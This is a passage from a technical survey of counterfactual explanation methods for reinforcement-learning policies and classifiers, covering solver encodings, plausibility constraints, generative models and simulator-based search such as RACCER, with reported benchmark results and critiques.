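One fix is to delete such states from the search, but this can remove paths that the proof depends on. It does no harm here, since at least five of the seven closest flips remain and all are at distance 1.

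In chess, with one factor per square, moving the black king from e6 to e7 takes two edits. Emptying e6 first leaves the board with no black king, and filling e7 first leaves it with two. A search that discards ill-formed boards discards both, so it never reaches the legal position with the king on e7. Neither king can ever move in such a search, because the board would first have to contain zero or two kings of that colour. If White wins an endgame only when the black king is on e7, the search could not find that explanation.

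A check can also leave a state reachable but make the search find it out of order. Suppose a passenger is waiting at Yellow to go to Green, and the altered state swaps the two places. Changing either factor first puts the passenger at the destination, which the check forbids. The search can still reach the swapped state in three steps, by putting the passenger in the taxi, changing the destination to Yellow and then moving the passenger to Green. If the policy keeps its action along this detour and flips at the end, a search that counts steps will record the flip at distance 3 instead of its true distance of 2. It may then return flips whose true distance is 3 as if they were equally close.

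To fix this, the search can pass through forbidden states but return only allowed ones. It must also continue past forbidden states in which the action changes. For example, a chess policy may well output a different move for a board without a king, and a search that stopped there would not reach the board with the king on another square. With this rule the original proof holds again, because every state on the path before the nearest allowed flip is either forbidden or keeps the action.

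The drawback is that the search has to generate every state closer than the answer, including the forbidden ones. On a chessboard, at 10,000 positions a second, that takes up to half a minute for a two-square change and up to two hours for a three-square one. The policy doesn't need to run on the forbidden boards, since the search expands them regardless of the policy's output. If no allowed state changes the policy's output, only a limit on distance will end the search.

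Another option is to choose factors so that each important change is a single edit. If each chess piece is one factor, moving a king takes one edit and doesn't pass through a board without a king. This also changes how distance is measured, so the nearest flip may be different.

### Translating the problem for a solver

A forbidden board can't block a solver's search, because the solver doesn't move from state to state. Three kinds of solver are common. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses about true-or-false variables and either finds values that make every clause true or proves that none exist. A MaxSAT solver also accepts soft clauses, and it satisfies every hard clause while minimizing the number or total weight of the soft clauses it breaks. A mixed-integer solver works with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

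To search for a counterfactual in this way, one has to encode five things:

- *The factors.* Taxi's passenger becomes five variables, one for each place, with clauses that make exactly one of them true.
- *The model.* A decision tree needs one clause for each path to a leaf with the unwanted output, to rule that path out.
- *The flip.* A hard clause requires a different output.
- *The distance.* Each factor gets a soft clause that it keeps its original value. Breaking the fewest soft clauses gives the smallest Hamming distance.
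- *The rules.* A hard clause such as "not both passenger at Yellow and destination Yellow" excludes an impossible state.

A mixed-integer solver can represent a ReLU unit with weighted sum z and output y by adding one extra variable h and one switch a:

y − h = z, 0 ≤ y ≤ M × a, 0 ≤ h ≤ M × (1 − a), a = 0 or 1

Here M is larger than any possible |z|. If a is 1, h must be 0 and y equals z. If a is 0, y must be 0 and h holds the negative part of z. The hardness of ReLU networks appears in practice because each unit adds one switch, and in the worst case the solver has to try every combination of switches.

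### Closest-world and conjunctive explanations

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses solvers to produce two kinds of explanation. Its running example is a classifier with three binary factors that outputs 1 if (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ is true. For the original input, (1, 0, 0), the classifier outputs 0.

For an output of 1, the hard clauses are "x₁ or x₃" and "x₂ or x₃". The soft clauses keep x₁ at 1, x₂ at 0 and x₃ at 0. Satisfying both hard clauses requires breaking one soft clause, either the one for x₂, which gives (1, 1, 0), or the one for x₃, which gives (1, 0, 1).

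A *closest-world* explanation lists all the nearest flips, as in "the output would have been 1 if x₂ or x₃ had been 1." It follows the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account of counterfactual statements, in which "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when B is true in all the closest worlds where A is true. The explanation is complete, but the list can be exponentially long.

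A *conjunctive* explanation gives one set of changes, together with the factors that have to stay as they are. Everything else can take any value. The example has two of these:

- change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1, and the output is 1 whatever x₃ is;
- change x₃ to 1, and the output is 1 whatever x₁ and x₂ are.

Computing one takes two passes over the factors. The first pass starts with every factor free to change. The solver fixes each factor in turn at its original value and checks whether a flip still exists. If so, the factor stays fixed. If the order is x₃, x₂, x₁, fixing x₃ at 0 still leaves the flip (1, 1, 0). Fixing x₂ at 0 as well leaves none, so x₂ has to change. Fixing x₁ at 1 still leaves (1, 1, 0), so the result is (1, 1, 0), which changes only x₂.

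The second pass determines which unchanged factors matter. If x₁ is free, the input could be (0, 1, 0), where the output is 0, so x₁ must stay at 1. If x₃ is free, the output is 1 either way. The second pass can skip the changed factors, because if one of them could take any value without affecting the new output, the first pass would already have restored its original value.

The first pass guarantees that no part of the change would be enough to flip the output, but a different change might alter fewer inputs. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ or (x₂ and x₃) is true, and the original input is (0, 0, 0). If the first pass starts with x₁, it finds that the output can be flipped without changing x₁, so it leaves x₁ fixed and changes both x₂ and x₃, even though changing x₁ alone would have worked.

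The guarantee about free factors can also be stricter than a reader needs. In Taxi, we might want to say that if the taxi had been one square south, the policy would have driven north whatever the destination. That includes Red, where the passenger already is, and training doesn't determine the policy's output in that state. If the policy does something else there, the explanation has to add that the destination stays at Yellow. Adding a hard clause that excludes the impossible state solves this problem.

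Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) also return more than one counterfactual. Their iterative method produces a region of them, so an explanation stays valid when the factors shift slightly and the user can choose among several counterfactuals.

### Run times and sizes

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their methods on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 factors and explained 3,755 predictions on a laptop. The models were boosted decision trees, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3 or 4, and small ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Boosted trees add up scores from their leaves, so the MaxSAT version puts these scores in the weights of the soft clauses. It finds small changes by calling the solver repeatedly.

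The search for conjunctive explanations finished in every case. On the trees it took 2.1 seconds on average, with a median of 0.5. Ignatiev and colleagues computed closest-world explanations only for the trees, and that search hit the five-minute limit in 428 cases, or 11%. When it finished, the number of nearest flips ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19, which is already more than most people would want to read.

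The table compares conjunctive explanations with three methods that return a single altered input. DiCE, as used here, samples inputs at random and then removes unnecessary changes. Growing Spheres samples from wider and wider shells around the original input. The third uses the penalty formulation of Wachter and colleagues.

| Method | Factors changed, trees | Factors changed, networks | Mean time, trees | Mean time, networks |
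|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 s | 0.3 s |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 | 5.5 s | 27.6 s |
| Penalty form | 20.6 | 20.1 | 41.1 s | 4.2 s |

The penalty form does badly here partly because it minimizes the total size of the changes, not their number. It also failed to return a valid flip for 8% of the trees' predictions and 11% of the networks'.

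DiCE changed fewer factors than the conjunctive explanation in 13% of cases on the trees and 20% on the networks, so the conjunctive explanation was not minimal under the Hamming distance in those cases. On one dataset of DNA sequences, the networks' conjunctive explanations changed 6.1 factors on average, and DiCE's changed 4.2. Someone who only wants a short list of changes may do just as well with DiCE, provided they check the result by running the model on it.

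The solver adds the guarantee about free factors, which is more useful for the trees than for the networks. On the trees, 58% of the factors were free on average, or 49% counting only the factors that the trees use. On the networks, only 17% were free, and 22% of the explanations covered only the single altered input. Many of the altered inputs lay just across the boundary between two outputs, where almost any further change would undo the flip. When Ignatiev and colleagues moved them further across by changing the same factors by different amounts, the share of free factors rose to 22% and the share of explanations that covered only one input fell to 12%.

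They also ran the second pass on the other methods' results, this time including the changed factors. For 23% of DiCE's altered inputs on the trees, at least one change was unnecessary, because the new output was certain whatever that factor's value. For the penalty form, the figure was 99%.

The solvers found explanations that changed too many factors for brute-force search. On a dataset with 54 factors, explanations of the networks changed nearly 11 factors on average. There are about 96 billion ways to choose 11 factors out of 54, before choosing their new values, but no explanation of a network took longer than 28 seconds to find.

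Ignatiev and colleagues treated every column of data as a number, and in the network experiments each factor could take any value between 0 and 1, so a two-valued factor could end up at 0.3, like race in the law-school example. A mixed-integer solver can restrict values to whole numbers, but the reported times are for searches without that restriction, and adding it could slow the search.

### Encoding a simpler stand-in

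Many models can't be encoded because they are too large or their owners won't reveal the weights. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) encodes a stand-in instead. It samples inputs near the original, labels them with the model's outputs and trains a random forest on them. The forest becomes the hard clauses and the original input becomes the soft ones. A set of soft clauses is then a counterfactual if removing all of it makes the remaining clauses consistent and removing only part of it does not.

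In one of their examples, a network predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. The stand-in has three trees, all of which predict "Democrat" for the member in question, so at least two must switch to change the result. Changing the vote on aid to El Salvador switches the first tree, the vote on physicians' fees switches the second, and the vote on education spending switches the third. Any two of these changes are enough, which gives three explanations. A fourth explanation changes the votes on El Salvador and the MX missile.

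However, these explanations hold for the forest, which agreed with the network on only about 92% of nearby inputs. Across the main experiments, average agreement ranged from 82% to 99%. Even high average agreement may not mean that the explanations hold for the network, since they lie near the boundary between outputs, where a stand-in is most likely to be wrong. Boumazouza and colleagues report the forests' accuracy but not how many of the counterfactuals change the original network's output, which they could check by running the network once per explanation.

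For networks that recognize handwritten digits in images of 784 black-or-white pixels, the encoded formulas had about 2,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, and each took about a second to build. Finding a first explanation was also fast. But the average number of explanations per image ranged from about 4,800 to 99,000, depending on the digit, and one image had 640,868. A later paper on the same method, *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges that a user can't manage so many. Scores that favour explanations that are short or also apply to similar inputs can narrow the list.

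### Rules about what a person could change

In *PACE*, Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) write the rules as an answer-set program, a list of logical statements from which a solver generates every combination of values that satisfies all of them. A separate neural network then classifies the combinations. The search starts with combinations that change one factor and allows more changes only if none of those flips the prediction.

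The test used a network that predicts from five factors whether someone earns more than $50,000. Under the rules, age and sex can't change. Education can move one level at a time, occupation can change only by following a list of permitted career moves, and weekly hours can go up or down by 5 or 10.

Under these rules, PACE found a flip for 24% of 1,000 people. DiCE found one for 74%, but only 4% of its explanations satisfied the rules, so roughly 3% of people received a permitted flip. DiCE was not given the rules, so this comparison mainly shows that unrestricted search rarely satisfies them by chance.

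Iakovets and colleagues ran a fairer test on 200 people, in which random search was also limited to the permitted changes. Random search and PACE each found flips for 29.5% of people, because the rules left so few alternatives that the search method hardly mattered. Looser rules raised the average number of permitted alternatives from 57 to 925. Trying all of them then found flips for 83% of people, compared with 76% for random search limited to 80 tries. The gap reached ten percentage points at an intermediate number of alternatives.

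PACE tries every permitted change up to its limit, so the low figure of 24% isn't a failure of the search. For most of these people, no small step in education, job or hours that the rules allow would change the prediction. A random search that returned nothing couldn't establish this, because it might have missed a change that works.

All of PACE's explanations were plausible by Iakovets and colleagues' measure, but they had defined "plausible" as obeying the rules. The rules allow a person with a Master's degree to go back to a Bachelor's. They also allow someone to gain a Master's without growing older, which is the incoherent advice that Gajcin and Dusparic warned about. As a check independent of the rules, Iakovets and colleagues measured the average distance from each altered input to its five nearest training examples. It was 0.35 for PACE and 0.94 for unrestricted search. We should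 expect part of that difference, because small steps from a real person's data tend to stay close to real data.

### Which method can handle which model

The table lists what each method needs, the largest problem in its published tests and what it guarantees.

| Method | Needs from the model | Largest test | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| STACHE | an action for any state | Taxi, with 500 states | finds all nearest untargeted flips |
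| Closest-world | the trees themselves | 60 factors, with 11% of all runs unfinished | finds all nearest flips |
| Conjunctive | the trees or the network's weights | 60 factors, networks with up to 1,121 weights | no part of the change is enough |
| ASTERYX | outputs for nearby inputs | 784 binary factors | holds for the stand-in only |
| PACE | an output for any input | five factors | fewest changes under the rules |

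The amount of searching STACHE and PACE must do depends on how many altered inputs are closer to the original than the answer is. Model size hardly matters, except through the time each run of the model takes. Both methods therefore suit large networks that have few input factors or whose output flips after one or two changes. The solver methods can handle dozens of factors and changes to many of them at once, but only if the model is small enough to encode.

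The solver experiments all used classifiers, although a policy that outputs the most probable action could be encoded the same way. Elashkin and Grumberg name faster solvers as a next step for STACHE. Chess is well beyond the sizes tested so far. The largest network that Ignatiev and colleagues encoded had 1,121 weights, while a Leela Chess Zero network's input uses more than 6,000 numbers just for the pieces on its eight boards.

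## Searching with recorded data, simulators and generative models

The exact methods need a policy small enough to encode, or a flip close enough to find by trying every nearer state. They also need someone to specify which states are allowed. Neither requirement is realistic for a policy that plays a complex video game. Other methods keep counterfactual states plausible by using recorded states, a statistical model of them, a network trained to generate similar ones, or the environment itself. These methods can all find valid flips, but most can't prove that no closer flip exists.

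### Starting from recorded states

The nearest recorded state with a different action is certainly possible, because it happened, but it may be very different from the original. In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) recorded 1,000 episodes of Canniballs, a gridworld in which the player eats weaker objects. For a given state, they looked for the most similar recorded state in which the agent had clearly different expectations, such as a much higher score. They found one for only 67% of their queries, and it differed from the original in about 1,755 entries of the grids that describe the state.

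A second stage can shorten the list of differences:

1. List the factors on which the recorded state differs from the original.
2. Change one of them back to its original value and run the policy.
3. If the action is still different from the original one, keep the factor at its original value. Otherwise restore the recorded value.
4. Go through the remaining differences again until a whole pass undoes nothing.

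The procedure requires few runs of the policy, at most 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 for two chess positions that differ on 30 squares. However, the result depends on the order in which the procedure considers the factors, and it is not always minimal, because undoing two changes together may preserve a flip that undoing either one alone destroys.

Undoing changes can also turn a plausible recorded state into an implausible one. Suppose the taxi and passenger in Taxi are both at Red and the destination is Yellow, and the nearest recorded state with another action has the taxi at Red and a passenger waiting at Yellow to go to Green. The passenger's location and the destination differ. Restoring the passenger's original location makes the policy pick up again, so that change has to stay. Restoring the original destination combines values from two real states into an impossible one, with the passenger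 waiting at Yellow to go to Yellow. The policy will probably still drive in that state, so the procedure accepts it.

Running a plausibility check after each step prevents this, but the procedure then stops at the recorded state, with two changes. It only mixes values from the two states it started with, so it never tries moving the passenger to Green, which would flip the action with one change. As in the exact search, the check can also block useful steps, so the procedure has to undo both halves of a king's move together.

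Some methods return only recorded inputs but use stricter criteria to choose them. FACE links recorded inputs that are close to each other, discards those in sparsely populated regions and follows the links from the original to an input with a different output. This favours alternatives that a person could reach through a series of realistic steps.

### Adding likelihood to the search

A model that estimates the probability p(s′) of an input can judge states that nobody recorded. There are two ways to use it. One adds a term to the objective,

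minimise d(s, s′) − α × log p(s′)

where α sets how much extra distance a gain in likelihood is worth. The other minimises distance alone but only accepts inputs with log p(s′) ≥ δ. A penalty always allows an unlikely input if it is close enough, while a threshold never does.

Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, built both options into a mixed-integer solver. Their method, LiCE, is designed for data that mix numbers and categories. It estimates likelihood with a sum-product network, which combines simple distributions in three kinds of node:

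- a leaf gives the probability of one factor's value, such as "salaried";
- a product node multiplies the probabilities of separate groups of factors;
- a sum node takes a weighted average of several distributions over the same factors.

Suppose 60% of loan applicants belong to a group in which 90% are salaried and 70% have a high income, and the other 40% belong to a group in which the figures are 20% and 30%. Within each group the two factors are independent. The probability of a salaried applicant with a high income is

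0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.378 + 0.024 = 0.402

Although the factors are independent within each group, they are linked in the whole population, because a salaried applicant probably belongs to the group with higher incomes.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which the solver can handle, but the logarithm of a sum is not linear. LiCE replaces each sum with its largest term, so here it would use 0.378 instead of 0.402, which lowers the logarithm from −0.91 to −0.97. At a node with m branches the error is at most ln m, and the approximation is always too low. An input that passes the threshold in the solver therefore also passes it under the full sum-product network, though the solver may reject a few inputs that should pass. Each branch of a sum adds one on-off variable, much like a ReLU unit in the exact encoding.

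LiCE then works as follows:

1. Fit the sum-product network to the training data.
2. Encode that network, the classifier and the possible values of each factor as linear constraints.
3. Add constraints for the flip, for factors that can't change and for those that can change in only one direction, such as age.
4. Minimise the distance, with the likelihood term or the threshold, for up to two minutes.
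5. Take up to ten of the best solutions and return the most likely.

Němeček and colleagues explained 500 predictions on each of three datasets, using a neural network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. The table gives the results for two of the datasets. After preparation, the Adult dataset, used to predict income, had nine factors, all discrete, and the German Credit dataset had 20, two of them continuous. "Usable" means the method found a flip that respected the limits on what can change. The other columns average over all valid flips, and a higher log-likelihood is better.

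| Method | Usable, Adult / Credit | Factors changed | Log-likelihood | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver without likelihood in the search | 100% / 99% | 2.2 / 2.3 | −17.8 / −43.6 | 1.5 s / 1.6 s |
| LiCE, likelihood term | 100% / 99% | 2.1 / 2.3 | −18.1 / −28.8 | 34 s / 3 s |
| LiCE, threshold at the median | 91% / 99% | 3.0 / 2.1 | −12.9 / −29.9 | 18 s / 3 s |
| FACE, nearest-neighbour links | 45% / 11% | 3.7 / 7.1 | −14.5 / −44.2 | 7 s / 5 s |
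| DiCE, gradient version | 65% / 3% | 4.5 / 8.7 | −21.0 / −51.0 | 18 s / 145 s |

On the Credit data, both versions of LiCE found far more likely inputs than the plain solver without changing more factors. On Adult, the likelihood term had no benefit at the chosen weight, while the threshold raised the likelihood but required about one more change. On the third dataset, which covers credit defaults, LiCE with the threshold found a flip for only 60% of inputs because it often ran out of time, and the average number of changes rose from 2.1 to 4.4. A looser threshold, set at the lower quartile of likelihood in the training data, found a flip for every input but hardly improved the likelihood.

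The success rates somewhat overstate LiCE's advantage. FACE and two other methods share the same maximum success rate on each dataset (79.8% of Adult inputs and 28.2% of Credit inputs), which suggests that their software searched for counterfactuals in only one of the two classes. The likelihood scores also favour LiCE, because they come from the same sum-product network that LiCE used in its optimisation.

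Němeček and colleagues checked the second problem with artificial data whose true probabilities they knew. LiCE's altered inputs scored well with 8 or 37 discrete factors. With 76 factors, LiCE ranked first when the other methods were penalized for failing to find a flip, but it ranked poorly on the inputs for which every method found one. They suspect that 10,000 training examples were too few for that many factors. A chess position has 64 factors with up to 13 values each, so a density model for chess would need far more data.

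The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of model. A threshold at the median rejects half of the real training inputs as implausible, which is hard to defend if the aim is only to exclude impossible states. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) adapts LiCE to records of which items a user clicked, bought or rated. Those records are mostly whole numbers or yes-or-no values, but they have one factor for every item on offer.

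### Greedy and evolutionary search

If the policy is too large for a solver, a heuristic search can use the same likelihood score or any other plausibility check. Greedy search tries every single-factor change, keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wanted action, and repeats until the policy chooses that action. On a chessboard, each round requires 768 runs of the policy, so ten rounds take less than a second at 10,000 positions a second. Greedy search fails when changes help only in combination, such as the two edits needed to move a king.

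Evolutionary search can find combinations of changes because it can alter several factors at once or merge two candidates. Gajcin and Dusparic cite a genetic algorithm by Dandl and colleagues that optimizes validity, closeness, few changes and resemblance to the data together. Such methods don't require the goals to be weighted in advance, since they can return several candidates, none of which is better than another on every goal. But two runs may give different answers, and combining half of one chessboard with half of another easily produces an illegal position with three kings. Using edits such as "relocate a piece" instead of "change a square" avoids many of these illegal positions.

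### Networks that generate states

Changing a video-game screen one factor at a time rarely produces anything that looks like the game. A generative model learns from recorded states how to produce new ones. It usually does this by turning each state into a short list of numbers, called its latent point, and learning to turn such points back into states. The search can then move through latent space instead of changing pixels directly, which makes realistic states more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

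Olson and colleagues built the first such method for Atari agents. They let a trained agent play for 40 million steps, with some random actions for variety. The agent's own network turns a screen into 256 numbers and then turns those into action probabilities. Four further networks, or pairs of networks, learn from the recordings:

- an encoder compresses the screen to 16 numbers;
- a discriminator tries to recover the action probabilities from those 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make it fail;
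- a generator rebuilds the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities together;
- a separate autoencoder, which compresses and restores data, turns the agent's 256 numbers into 128 that are better suited to searching.

Because the encoder learns to leave out anything that reveals the action, the generator has to get that information from the action probabilities. To explain a screen, the method uses gradient descent to find a 128-number point that is close to the starting point but makes the wanted action more probable. It then decodes the new point into action probabilities and gives them to the generator with the original 16 numbers. The 16 numbers should keep the background the same, and the new probabilities should change whatever influences the action.

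Setting the wanted action's probability directly to 1 would be simpler, but the agent rarely produces such probabilities, so the generator could return an unrealistic screen. The method avoids this, but one published example from the game Seaquest still shows two submarines where there should be one. Olson and colleagues thought automatic scores often measure the wrong thing.

A more basic weakness of the method is that its training doesn't directly require the agent to take the wanted action on the finished screen. The gradient descent checks only that the latent point leads to that action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), which Olson co-authored, reports that this indirect training was not enough to change the agent's decision reliably.

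### Translating a state from one action to another

Huber and colleagues treat the task as translation. All states in which the agent moves left form one group, all states in which it moves right form another, and a network learns to translate a state from one group to the other, much as image software turns horses into zebras. Their generator G takes a state s and a wanted action a′ and returns G(s, a′) in one step. Three kinds of penalty shape it:

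- A discriminator learns to tell real states from generated ones, and the generator pays when it fails to fool it.
- The same discriminator learns to predict the agent's action, and the generator pays when the prediction for its output is not a′.
- Translating a state to a′ and then back to the original action a should restore it, so the generator pays for the difference ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁.

The last penalty discourages needless changes, since the generator must be able to undo every change it makes. The method needs only states labelled with the agent's actions, not the agent's weights. Huber and colleagues also prepared the recordings more carefully than their predecessors, dropping states in which the agent had acted at random and removing duplicates. They also balanced the number of examples per action, because a good agent uses some actions far more than others.

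The reported results are better than the earlier method's on several automatic measures. However, the generator still targets the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action rather than the action itself. The method's real validity therefore depends on how accurate that prediction is for generated states, which differ from the recorded states the discriminator was trained on.

*GANterfactual-RL* was made for images, and it did much worse when Gajcin and Dusparic applied it to two gridworlds. In one gridworld, 58% of its altered states produced the desired action, and in the other, 46% did. For agents given a tenth of the training, the figures were 55% and 20%. A poorly trained agent acts more erratically, so its actions divide the states into groups that are hard to tell apart.

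### Moving towards a recorded case

Yeh and colleagues train one autoencoder to reconstruct the state and predict three outcomes: the agent's expected score, its confidence in its choice, and the gap between its best and worst options. They don't target actions, although the method also allows categorical targets. They compare three ways of altering a state. The first returns the nearest recorded state with the desired outcome. The second moves through latent space in a straight line from the original state towards that recorded state, and stops once the predicted outcome is different enough. The third follows the gradient of the predicted outcome and doesn't use recorded states.

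The second and third methods also adjust the latent point to make the result more plausible. An autoencoder tends to reconstruct familiar inputs well and distort unfamiliar ones. The methods therefore decode the point, pass the result through the autoencoder again, and move the point to reduce the difference between the result and its reconstruction. The number of entries that differ between the two serves as an anomaly score.

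| Environment and method | Difference from original | Anomaly score | Counted as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canniballs, nearest recorded | 1,755 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Canniballs, towards recorded | 5.5 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Canniballs, gradient | 18.9 | 12.6 | 99% |
| StarCraft II, nearest recorded | 1,746 | 7.5 | 100% |
| StarCraft II, towards recorded | 1,235 | 30.4 | 67% |
| StarCraft II, gradient | 83 | 33.7 | 97% |

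In Canniballs, moving towards the recorded case reduced the difference from 1,755 entries to between five and six. However, validity was tested with the predictor at the latent point. Nobody gave the decoded state to the agent to confirm that its outlook had changed, and a shift in latent space that decodes to almost the same grid may not change that outlook. The anomaly score has a similar flaw, because it comes from the autoencoder that produced the states.

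For StarCraft II, Yeh and colleagues added a more independent check by labelling 4,176 generated scenes by hand for faults such as half-drawn units. They used the labels to set a threshold that identified faulty scenes with 95% accuracy. Out of 600 queries, the plausibility adjustment reduced the number of faulty scenes from 20 to 4 for the method that moves towards a recorded case, but only from 48 to 46 for the method that follows the gradient. Training the autoencoder and outcome predictors together made a larger difference to the gradient method, which produced 107 faulty scenes when the autoencoder first learned only to rebuild states and the predictors were trained later.

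### From a latent point to a definite state

A latent point is continuous, so decoding it into a discrete state takes two stages. The decoder first gives a probability for each value of each factor, and the software then picks one value per factor, usually the most probable. The second stage can make a counterfactual invalid, implausible or both.

Suppose a latent point lies between two possible Taxi states. In one, the passenger is at Yellow and bound for Green, and in the other, at Red and bound for Yellow. The decoder may give the passenger a 51% chance of being at Yellow and the destination a 51% chance of being Yellow. Choosing the most probable value for each factor then makes Yellow both the passenger's location and the destination, which the rules forbid.

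Choosing definite values can also change the action. If the search gave the policy probabilities, the policy may no longer switch actions once every value is definite, as in the staircase example. The search should therefore choose the values first, then run both the plausibility check and the original policy on the finished state. To be meaningful, a success rate should count only the states that pass the check and still switch the policy's action.

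Images hide this problem, because a slightly grey pixel is still a usable pixel. In a gridworld, half a wall isn't a wall.

### Diffusion for categories

Few generative methods exist for policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods based on counterfactual states among the 54 works it grouped together. It also includes a failed example, a generated Ms. Pac-Man screen on which the agent would supposedly move left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the screen. Newer generative techniques have so far made more progress with classifiers than with policies.

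*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data step by step. To explain a prediction, the method adds noise to the original input and then uses the model to remove it, while the classifier's gradient steers each step towards the wanted class. This steering is standard for numerical features, but doing it exactly for categorical features would require running the classifier on every combination of values at every step.

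They avoid this by softening each category into a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. If the model gives value i the probability πᵢ, the softened entry is

x̃ᵢ = exp((gᵢ + log πᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((gⱼ + log πⱼ) / τ)

where each g is a random number and τ is the "temperature". Leaving the random numbers out, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stay the same at τ = 1 and become about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature therefore gives nearly definite values, but it also makes the gradients erratic or lets them vanish. Zhang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it as they go. Each step adds a multiple of the classifier's gradient to the logarithms of the probabilities, and the last step picks the largest entry of each list.

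On four datasets, 94% to 99% of the counterfactuals produced the target class, compared with 57% to 73% for the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues. Generating 100 counterfactuals took half a second or less. Their mix of categories resembled that of real inputs in the target class.

The tests provide little evidence about board games, though, because the datasets had only one to three categorical factors each and the distance measure ignored them. On the numerical factors, the diffusion method's results were much further from the originals than the gradient method's. In one lending dataset, the classifier's decisions depended mostly on the credit score and little on the length of the loan, but the diffusion method tended to change the length too, unlike rival methods. This is a weakness in an explanation, since a reader will assume that the length mattered, although Zhang and colleagues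 count it as a strength because the results look more like typical approved loans. Undoing unnecessary changes afterwards would help, with the same risk to plausibility as before.

### Searching through a simulator

A simulator needs neither a density model nor a list of rules, because every state it reaches is possible. Gajcin and Dusparic's RACCER looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the policy takes the wanted action. It scores each sequence A by

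L = αR + βF + γS

and all three parts lie between 0 and 1, with lower values being better:

- R is the length of the sequence, scaled to this range;
- F is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would choose these actions;
- S is 1 minus the probability that, after these actions, the policy takes the wanted action.

F is meant to keep the explanation consistent with how the agent behaves. If an agent nearly always fetches the blue key, "it would have gone to the door if it had the red key" describes a situation the agent would hardly ever bring about. S matters when the environment involves chance, because the same actions can lead to different states.

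The search grows a tree from the present state:

1. Walk down the tree to a state that the search hasn't expanded, balancing branches that have scored well against those it has rarely tried.
2. Try every action there and add the resulting states to the tree. If an action has several possible results, sample them.
3. Score each new state. To estimate S, replay the whole sequence several times and count how often the policy ends up taking the wanted action.
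4. Pass the scores back up the tree, and repeat.
5. At the end, discard every state in which the policy doesn't take the wanted action, and return the best of the rest.

Gajcin and Dusparic ran 300 rounds with ten replays per state and at most 20 actions, and weighted the three parts equally. With six available actions, this takes roughly 18,000 replays per explanation.

The method was tested in two environments. In Stochastic GridWorld, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column, while trees and walls in the middle column block its way and can grow back. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal, and on icy squares a move may leave it where it was. The table compares RACCER with *GANterfactual-RL* for fully trained agents.

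| | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Answers with the wanted action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Answers that obey the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Factors changed | 19% | 11% | 61% | 14% |
| R (length) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| F (unlike the agent) | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
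| S (uncertainty) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER leads on the fairest measure, the share of all questions that received a valid answer, by 75% to 58% in GridWorld and 81% to 46% in Frozen Lake. These gaps are smaller than the second row suggests. The last three rows are less informative. Gajcin and Dusparic gave a generated state the worst possible score of 1 whenever it didn't appear in a search tree built from the original. Scores so close to 1 mean that the tree hardly ever contained the generated states, so we can learn little from them about how far those states were from the originals.

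Most of the questions RACCER failed to answer were about actions that a well-trained agent would never take in the given situation. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never needs to go left. By the paper's count, such actions account for 80 of the 123 failures in GridWorld and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake. A method that could also move the dragon might be able to answer these questions.

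The scoring can favour explanations that are true but trivial. For example, a user might ask why the Taxi policy picks up its passenger instead of driving south. The best sequence by all three criteria is probably to pick up the passenger, because that takes one action, the agent would certainly choose it, and the policy then drives south. The resulting explanation, "it would drive south if the passenger were already aboard", only describes what happens next. Moving the taxi one square away gives a more useful contrast, but it scores worse on F because the policy wouldn't make that move itself.

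### Speed and realism in a bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares the two approaches on a larger problem. The policy moves bicycles between five stations, and its state has 38 factors, such as the number of bikes at each station, the weather and the type of day. The test covered 100 states in which the choice of action mattered most, and a counterfactual could lead to any different action.

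Besides the tree search, RACCER has two evolutionary versions, each with 100 candidates over 24 generations. RACCER-Advance evolves sequences of future actions. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and evolves different past actions, which suits questions about how the present could have been different.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per explanation | under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
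| Plausible | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Factors changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |

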